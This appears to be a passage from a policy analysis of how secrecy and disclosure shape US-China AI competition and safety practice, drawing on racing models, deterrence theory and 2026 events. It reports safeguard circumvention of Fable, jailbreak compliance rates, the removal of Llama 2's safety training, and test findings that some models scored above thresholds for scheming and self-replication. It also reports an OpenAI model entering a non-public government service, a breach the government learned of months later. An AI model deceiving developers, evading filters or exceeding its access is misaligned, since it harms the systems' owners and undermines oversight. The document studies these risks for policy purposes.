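Small developers gain something when researchers share ideas, because a small group then needs only to add the last missing one. In a closed field each group has to make every discovery itself, which Bostrom expects to favour the largest groups disproportionately. China has many medium-sized laboratories that could benefit from sharing, although sharing only within China would give them much of the same advantage.

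Bostrom also considers a developer that starts open and closes later. This could avoid most of the long-term disadvantages of openness, since early results would probably have spread anyway. But if a developer can close whenever it likes, its present openness is not a credible promise to share later. Xi's offer to share AI with other countries has this weakness, because the Chinese government can still restrict future releases.

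In the paper, Bostrom tried to work out what would be good for the world, not to predict what governments would do, and he called his conclusions tentative. The mechanism is still useful for prediction. A government that wants to keep a long lead can be expected to guard its methods even when it is willing to publish test scores.

### When states show a weapon and when they hide it

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), by the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, examines the related choice of whether to reveal military secrets. It begins with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. The machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not told anyone about it.

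Revealing a weapon can make it useless. Unlike a tank, a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw stops working once the enemy learns of the flaw and repairs it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans lost much of this ability and took years to recover part of it.

Green and Long suggest that officials deciding whether to reveal a capability ask how unusual it is and how cheaply the rival could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command systems. The United States kept it secret because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses quite easily. But in 1983 the Americans revealed that they had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications,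 to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Other countries could intercept communications in similar ways, and new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets.

Green and Long (2019) similarly concluded in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to reveal a secret capability if others could duplicate it and if the adversary may be unable to counter it.

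A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical information. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach more generally, arguing that a navy can convince others that its missiles will hit ships at a certain distance without revealing the missiles' design.

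A state may reveal something for reasons other than deterrence. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that it may want rivals to spend money defending against a weapon they only partly understand.

### Weights, methods, scores and existence

The table applies both lines of argument to an advanced AI model.

| What a state could disclose | What a rival gains | Main reason to disclose | Main reason to hide |
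|---|---|---|---|
| The model's existence | Knowledge that such a model is possible | Deterrence | The rival may speed up its own work |
| Test scores | An estimate of how far behind it is | Deterrence or prestige | Scores may bring sanctions or reveal a weakness |
| Methods | Faster progress, especially if it has more chips | Help from other researchers | The lead shrinks |
| Weights | The model's abilities at once | Users and influence abroad | The lead disappears until the next model |

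A model that is good at finding software flaws is the closest AI equivalent of the secret weapons that Green and Long describe. A government could prove it had such a model by revealing one flaw. The software's owners would fix that flaw, but the model could look for others. Such a model might therefore be easier to use as a deterrent than a single secret technique, as long as the government kept the weights to itself.

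Copying matters more for AI than for submarines because a third country can copy a file more easily than a submarine fleet. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence*, an exchange about Green and Long's article.

### The American order on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous requests, including many about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defending computer systems.

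Three days later the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch the models off for every customer to comply. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

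Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the official reason in a letter that Reuters saw. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's filters.

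The government reversed the order in stages. On 26 June it let a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for its foreign partners.

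Officials also kept some control over later decisions. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

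By Green and Long's test of uniqueness, the order protected very little, because a Chinese intelligence officer would not have needed Fable to do the work in the Amazon report. Anthropic reports that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable. Every model it tested could also produce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

These were Anthropic's own tests, and the company wanted its product back on sale. Officials may also have feared that someone would find a better way around the filters and reach the abilities Fable shares with Mythos. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so concern about that model fits the theory much better.

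The order restricted who could use the models, not what Anthropic published about them. Anthropic already kept the weights private, and the models' existence was public. On the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. The government was therefore publicising American abilities while limiting access to them, much as it had with stealth aircraft.

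Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Worry about losing access also makes open Chinese models more attractive.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can learn from a closed model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. Companies often distil their own models. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

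American companies object when competitors distil their models in breach of their terms of use. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials called the accusation groundless and accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese companies.

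The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Anthropic identified the companies from account and network records that outsiders can't inspect, and American developers have a commercial interest in attributing their competitors' success to copying. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train its V3 base model on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages in its training data contained many of them.

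Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million, or about a thousandth of one percent of the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4 Pro. Distillation on that scale could not have replaced DeepSeek's own training, but it might have helped in the later stages, when developers use much smaller sets of good examples to teach a model how to reason or use tools. DeepSeek's experiment with 800,000 examples shows how useful such a set can be.

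Fear of copying has already changed what companies disclose. Since September 2024 OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning models from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In distillation, where one model is trained on another's outputs, the student model can learn more from a worked solution than from a final answer. DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, shows its reasoning, and its licence expressly allows others to distil it, as American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing to their models.

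Distillation also weakens Bostrom's assumption that a developer can protect its lead by not publishing. If millions of people can query a closed model online, competitors can too, and they can train their own models on its answers. To prevent this completely, a government would have to keep the model off the public internet, which would cost the developer most of its income.

### Chinese limits on staff and company sales

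Bostrom notes that ideas also spread when researchers and interns change jobs. China has tried to control this route even while its companies publish papers and model weights.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. People who did travel had to report their plans in advance and brief the authorities when they returned. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company was holding their passports.

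China has reason to restrict foreign travel by DeepSeek's staff even though it lets the company publish its methods. A paper contains only what its authors chose to include, while a researcher can answer further questions, describe failed experiments, or take a job with a competitor. The restrictions are also partly meant to keep scarce specialists in China, which would matter even if they knew no secrets.

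The Manus case involved people, technology and ownership. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. Its founders developed it in China and moved the company's headquarters to Singapore in 2025. In December 2025, Meta announced it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) opened a review in January 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that two of the founders could not leave China. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to unwind it.

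The government probably issued the order to keep a successful company and its engineers under Chinese influence, not to protect a secret frontier model. Manus had built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and foreign customers could already use it. The order also served as a warning to other founders that moving to Singapore would not put their companies beyond Beijing's reach.

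Unwinding a sale is a poor way to keep a secret. If Meta gave back its shares, its engineers would still know what they had learned from their new colleagues. China's registration rule of October 2026 could stop a transfer earlier, because companies must report sales of listed AI technologies before exporting them.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

Anthropic published some of its AI-assisted cryptography research and withheld some. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described a strong attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November the company announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that independent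 cryptographers said this attack was not practical.

The companies disclosed less about a separate set of findings. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, called for a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption, citing private reports from AI companies. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses, or exactly when.

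This is close to the middle course that Green and Long describe, because the companies revealed that the weaknesses existed but not how to exploit them. But the purpose was different, because the government wanted people to adopt the countermeasure. If American intelligence agencies had mainly wanted to use the weaknesses against China, they would have had good reason to say nothing, since Chinese organisations can replace their encryption too.

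The American government may have cared more about protecting its own country's systems, or it may have expected others to find the weaknesses soon, which would make keeping them secret less valuable. The companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and each had made its findings without the other's help.

Green and Long warn that an adversary may not believe a claim that comes without proof. But in December, when OpenAI and Anthropic withheld details of their cryptography research, many people feared something much worse than the companies had described. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports speculation that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin's price fell sharply. Naming the affected algorithms might have calmed people who used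 other algorithms, but it would also have told attackers where to look.

A Chinese laboratory might well have gone to its government first too. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days and banned sharing details of unpublished flaws with most foreign organisations. The rules concern products, so it is unclear whether they would cover a weakness in the underlying mathematics. But officials could classify such a finding as a state secret.

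### Imitation, stronger models or domestic politics

There is little evidence that the two governments were imitating each other. China's travel limits and its order on Manus came before the American order of June 2026, so they can't have copied it. China's draft export catalogue came four months after the American order, but the two restrict different things. The American order stopped foreigners from using models online, while the Chinese draft exempts online use and controls transfers of the technology. Washington had also lifted its restrictions by the time the draft appeared.

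The idea that both governments were reacting to stronger models explains more. The American government restricted Anthropic's models over fears about cyberattacks and asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. In the same month, Chinese officials, who had also been worried by Mythos, were discussing limits on their own best models. Governments facing the same danger could have reached similar decisions independently. This explanation does not fit the travel limits, which began more than a year before Mythos, or the order on Manus.

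Domestic politics may explain why the US government treated Anthropic so harshly. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department declared it a supply-chain risk in March. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, described the June order as a reversal. Combs (2026), in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, raised the possibility of a political motive three days after the order. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the order's legal authority and the facts behind it.

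OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order that took effect immediately. This difference could reflect a political motive but does not prove one, because Anthropic had already released its model and OpenAI had not. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved Fable's release beforehand. Officials who simply wanted to hurt the company could have objected then. Security fears probably prompted the order, and the earlier feud may have made officials less willing to negotiate first.

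Industrial policy best explains China's measures on staff and company sales. The government wants successful AI companies to stay Chinese, and American competition for talent makes this more urgent.

### Secrecy without a state project

Private American companies were withholding their work well before these government interventions. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, training compute and training methods out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2026, Anthropic decided on its own that the first Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

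If a Chinese company closed its best model, that would therefore not show that the state had taken charge. A government order, or a version available only to officials, would be stronger evidence.

The American government now gets early access to some models from private companies, which still own the models and keep the weights. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for developers to offer certain frontier models to the government up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. After the dispute over Fable, Anthropic promised to expand officials' early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for testing. Officials can therefore examine a model while the public knows little about it.

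## How rivalry and secrecy affect safety practice

Whether secrecy makes AI safer depends partly on what developers do when they think a rival is close behind. Researchers have studied this with simple mathematical models since 2013, but disagree about whether racing developers take more care when they know how far ahead or behind they are.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Three quantities describe each team:

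- **Capability** is how good the team is at building AI. Chance sets it, and in the simplest case it can be anything from 0 to 1.
- **Safety effort** is a number from 0 to 1 that the team chooses. It is also the probability that the team's AI works safely if the team wins. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- **Enmity** is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who builds a safe AI. At 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

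A team's score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the team with the highest score wins. A safe win is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus enmity.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1, neither of which knows anyone's capability, including its own. They are in the same position, so they choose the same safety effort, *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its effort by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and each extra win is worth *s*. But its AI is also 0.01 less likely to be safe in the half of races that it would have won anyway. Neither team wants to change its effort when the gain equals the loss:

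0.01 × *s* = 0.01 × 1/2

Each team therefore chooses a safety effort of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is also 1/2.

Now suppose both teams know both capabilities. The second team can overtake the leader only if its safety effort is lower than the leader's by more than the lead. If the leader has a lead of 0.3 and a safety effort of 0.5, the second team can win with a safety effort just below 0.2. It will try, because it gets nothing if it loses and a 20 percent chance of success is better than that. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its own safety effort to 0.3, because the second team would then have to abandon safety completely to win.

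With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety effort equals its lead. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so the leader's average safety effort is 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 2/3. Knowing each other's capabilities has therefore raised the risk from 1/2 to 2/3. In three races out of four, the leader takes less care than it would have without that knowledge, and it takes more only when its lead is larger than 1/2.

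The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability. Its formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case in both columns, but a real developer usually knows a good deal about its own models. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a team may know its resources and still not know how hard AI is to build. That was a fair description of the field in 2013, but a developer that now releases a new model every few months has a better idea of the difficulty. The relevant comparison for such a developer is between the last two rows, where hiding capabilities makes no difference at an enmity of 1 and increases the risk at 1/2.

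More teams also make the race more dangerous when capabilities are public. With an enmity of 1, the risk rises from 67 percent for two teams to 83 percent for five. By this reasoning, merging a country's laboratories would reduce the danger, although a merged Chinese project would still have American rivals.

### What publishing methods does to the leader

Publishing test scores only shows rivals how capable a developer is, while publishing methods also shrinks the developer's lead. A developer with a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety effort of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If it publishes its methods and its lead falls to 0.3, the risk rises to 70 percent.

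Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries could also build trust and so reduce enmity. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety effort equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If publication halves the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 and halves enmity from 1 to 0.5, the safety effort stays at 0.6. Publication therefore makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

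There is little sign that Chinese openness has much reduced enmity between China and the United States, though enmity can't be measured. Chinese developers released many strong models in 2025 and 2026, while American companies accused them of copying and the US government limited foreign access to American models.

Suppose a published safety technique lets developers get the same protection with half the loss of speed. The second team would then have to give up twice as much safety to catch up, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 could maintain a safety effort of 0.6 even at an enmity of 1. Even a developer that keeps its other methods secret therefore has a reason to publish safety research.

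The model assumes one race with one winner, while real developers compete over a series of AI systems and can learn from small accidents. It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, in which careless developers move faster but bear the risk of disaster themselves. That assumption fits an ordinary product failure, such as a chatbot that embarrasses its maker, better than it fits an AI system that helps someone attack a power grid.

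### Where later models disagree

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races in which a disaster affects every state and the more capable state does not always win. It calls a race more decisive the more a small lead improves the chance of winning, and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The 2013 model describes the most decisive race possible, because the higher score always wins.

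Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but have more reason to cut corners when they learn they are close. Both effects appear in the two-team example, and the researchers do not conclude that information is harmful in general. For China and the United States, whose public models are only months apart, their argument suggests that accurate test scores could increase the pressure to hurry.

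When a rival keeps a programme secret, governments guess at its size, and they can guess far too high. In early 1960, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have more than a hundred intercontinental missiles ready by the middle of 1961. Satellite photographs helped bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25 in September 1961, and the true number of launchers was about four. The United States had meanwhile expanded its own missile programme, partly out of fear of this "missile gap". American officials might similarly believe that a secret Chinese AI project was much larger than it really was.

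*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states use a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. In this model, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up with the leader if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. It is more likely to take the risk if hostility is high and it is capable enough to benefit. Publishing methods could encourage a rival either to wait or to take the risk, since it might make the rival less hostile but would make it more capable.

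The leading state could also share knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. Sharing on these terms is more selective than releasing model weights, which gives the same benefit to countries that promised nothing.

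*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a September 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. It models two companies that can each change speed at any time, where danger depends on how far the more advanced company has gone beyond what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger, both companies may race or both may slow down, and either outcome is stable. Faster safety research makes slowing down easier to sustain, but even very fast research does not rule out a race.

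In that model, a company sets its speed according to both companies' capabilities, so it has to be able to see what its rival has built. Information therefore plays almost the opposite role from the one it had in 2013. Public test scores may frighten companies that are racing, but companies that have agreed to slow down need something like them to check that the agreement is holding. A secret state project would undermine such an agreement even if it were run carefully.

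Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that safety researchers have less time to study models of any given ability if developers move on sooner. Suppose researchers need ten months to learn how to control one generation of models. If competition brings out the next generation after six months, they start on it four months behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

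Some evidence suggests that developers adjust their precautions in response to their rivals'. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy to let it relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include publicly acknowledging the change and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. No Chinese developer is known to have published a similar rule, although few have published safety policies detailed enough to include one.

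### What Chinese developers publish about danger

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. Some also measure whether a model could escape its developer's control. Ordinary safety tests mostly check whether a chatbot gives offensive or illegal answers.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asks a panel of experts to grade leading developers on safety. It published two editions of its AI Safety Index in 2025:

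| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D− |

Chinese developers received the lowest grades in both editions, but by winter Z.ai and DeepSeek were level with xAI and Meta. The summer edition found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities. The main division on this measure was between those three companies and all the others, both American and Chinese, so rivalry between the two countries does not fully explain it.

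The grades also reflect what companies publish more than what they do. The institute warned that its criteria reward self-governance and information-sharing, which are less common in Chinese companies, and that Chinese developers already have to follow government rules. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek had not published the results.

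DeepSeek did publish some safety results that month, in a *Nature* paper on its R1 model. Without additional filters, the model was about as safe as a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. The tests mostly concerned harmful answers rather than dangerous capabilities, and the results appeared eight months after the model was released for anyone to download. DeepSeek's later report on V4 has no safety chapter.

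Safety promises by Chinese AI companies have had a limited effect. In May 2024 Zhipu, now Z.ai, joined an international agreement in Seoul that committed developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the following February. Zhipu missed the deadline. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance to test their models and be more open about their safety measures, but these did not require them to publish particular results.

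### The Shanghai laboratory's framework

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published far more about these dangers. In July 2025 it released a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Under the framework, a model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, and if it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or release.

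The developer assesses a model by where people will use it, who might cause harm with it, and which abilities would make that harm possible. The same model could therefore be acceptable inside a locked laboratory but not as a public download. This matters especially for open weights, because the developer cannot know where people will run them.

The laboratory published test results with the framework. Its researchers examined Chinese and foreign models in seven areas and found that none had crossed a red line:

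| Area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research by AI systems | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models below it, some reasoning models above |
| Deception and scheming | Most models below it, some reasoning models above |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models above the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Could not rule out that most models were above it |
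| Collusion between AI systems | Tested in multi-agent experiments |

The researchers were unusually frank that firmer claims about biological and chemical weapons would need a much more detailed assessment. In February 2026 they published an update covering five of the areas, with harder tests of cyberattacks. These results predate Mythos and are now old for a field in which new models appear every month.

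This is good evidence that a Chinese state-backed laboratory can publish research on catastrophic risks, but weaker evidence about how it would treat bad news about its own best model. A report that compares many developers' models does the laboratory little harm and adds to its reputation. A finding that its own unreleased model could design a weapon would be embarrassing, might help someone misuse similar models, and could well become a state secret.

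### What Chinese rules require

China's main official statement on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee issued the first version in September 2024, and a second followed a year later under the direction of the internet regulator. The second version gives more attention to loss of human control and to models that spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also proposes grading risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed.

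The framework is guidance that recommends testing, monitoring and sharing information about threats, but it does not oblige a company to publish a dangerous-capability test or send one to the government.

The 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to disclose some information to the authorities, but not to the public. Before offering a service that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a safety assessment and register with the authorities. A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks to check. In one test, the company takes at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

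The list of 31 risks mainly concerns content. It covers political subversion, discrimination, violations of business ethics and infringement of personal rights, along with accuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine. A model could pass the test and still be very good at breaking into computers. The authorities publish the names of registered services but not their test results, so foreigners can learn little from the system, even about the risks it covers.

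The rules also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A state-run project that served only the armed forces or a ministry would therefore not have to register under them. Other government bodies could still test its model, and a project with high-level backing would probably have its own reviewers. But those reviewers might answer to the same officials who wanted the project to succeed, and no outsider could check their work.

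### Open weights and closed models

Outsiders can check an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and run on its own computers. When its testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

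The Commerce Department had an obvious interest in making Chinese models look unsafe. But DeepSeek could not stop or delay the tests, and anyone who doubted the result could download the same weights and repeat the tests. A foreign government would need the developer's help to test a closed Chinese model as thoroughly.

In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, for less than $200. If testing reveals such a problem in an open model, the developer cannot recall the weights or make people stop using them, whereas Anthropic was able to switch off Fable for every customer in June 2026.

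Chinese developers have promoted open weights partly because security teams can inspect the models, modify them and use them for defensive work, as The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This argument is strongest for defenders who cannot get access to a model like Mythos, such as a hospital or a small bank, but it weakens when they need months to repair the flaws a new model finds, because attackers can start exploiting those flaws the day the weights are released.

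| | Open weights | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders test it? | Yes, including with safeguards removed | Only as far as the developer allows |
| Can the developer fix a fault? | Only in new copies | Yes, for all users |
| Can the developer stop misuse? | No | Often, by blocking accounts |
| Can the developer hide a danger? | With difficulty | More easily |
| Can the developer withdraw the model? | No | Yes |

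A closed model is safer than an open one mainly when its developer looks for dangers and acts on them. Outsiders still have some chance to notice problems in a closed model that is released to the public, as when Amazon researchers got around Fable's filters. A secret state-run model would lack this check. Because criminals could not use it, it could be the safest arrangement if its managers were careful, but it could also be the most dangerous if they were not.

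A developer of open models cannot undo a release, so it has more reason to test beforehand. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that it was still less capable in both areas than OpenAI's best closed model, and that releasing it would add little to the biological capabilities of existing open models, some of which were Chinese.

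That comparison is sensible for a single release, but repeating it can gradually weaken standards. If each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last open one, small increases in danger can add up to a large one that nobody decided to accept. Chinese and American developers can each justify a release by pointing to the other's latest one, much as the teams in the 2013 model reduce their precautions in response to each other.

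Developers can also make weights safer to release. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere showed in 2025 that filtering text related to biological weapons out of a model's training data made the model resist later attempts to teach it that knowledge, even with up to 300 million tokens of such text. The model could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. Outsiders could more easily check whether a Chinese developer had done the same if it disclosed its training data, but this is what Chinese developers disclose least.

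### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Governments can also share information with each other that they keep from the public. China and the United States held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the only concrete understanding the two countries had reached on AI, and notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American government.

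Talks resumed in September 2026, this time within regular US-China trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry, which announced the talks, is also responsible for the export catalogue.

Xi then visited Washington, where the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House's statement called the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government's called it AI. The official notice from Xinhua did not define an incident, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit as light on details.

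In November, before another meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not list testing as a topic.

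Exchanging test methods would be easier than exchanging results. An American official could explain how to test whether a model can break into a network without disclosing any model's score, so the exchange would reveal little about who was ahead. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan has suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder progress.

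The incident channel is meant for more sensitive information. As of mid-November, EconoTimes had found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents governments had to report or what should happen after an alert. A government could stay silent about almost anything without clearly breaking the agreement. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side might also mistake a technical accident for an attack.

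A hotline between governments, or even a firm duty to warn each other, would depend on companies telling their own officials first. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, but the Australian publication Information Age reported that the government did not learn of the breach until September.

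China has one advantage here. Since November 2025 its network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. This requirement would cover an AI agent that broke into a Chinese company's systems, but perhaps not a model that deceived its developers during training without causing a cybersecurity incident.

Officials running a secret project would face a harder choice about whether to warn other countries. If their model escaped and began attacking foreign computers, an alert could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would also reveal that the model existed and roughly what it could do. They might delay until they were sure other countries would notice anyway, when a warning would be least useful. ThePrint reports that Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, considered shared incident monitoring an important starting point even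 though she expected limited results from the talks.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement, as he described it, goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. It is a promise about conduct, and neither country would have to prove compliance by showing the other its military systems.

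### The *Qiushi* essay and planned safety standards

The November essay in *Qiushi* is best known for warning that AI might threaten human survival, but its author, who signs as Qing Yuan, also complains that countries have no common rules on which AI vulnerabilities to report, how serious they must be and whom to tell. According to the essay, several flaws in widely used open-source models came to light in 2026, and one harmed companies in dozens of countries while incompatible rules delayed the response.

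The essay mentions open source as both a danger and a benefit. It blames criminals who used open-source tools to mass-produce fake content, but also calls for developers to share safety technology openly, including tools for tracing vulnerabilities and detecting deepfakes. It does not propose restricting the release of model weights.

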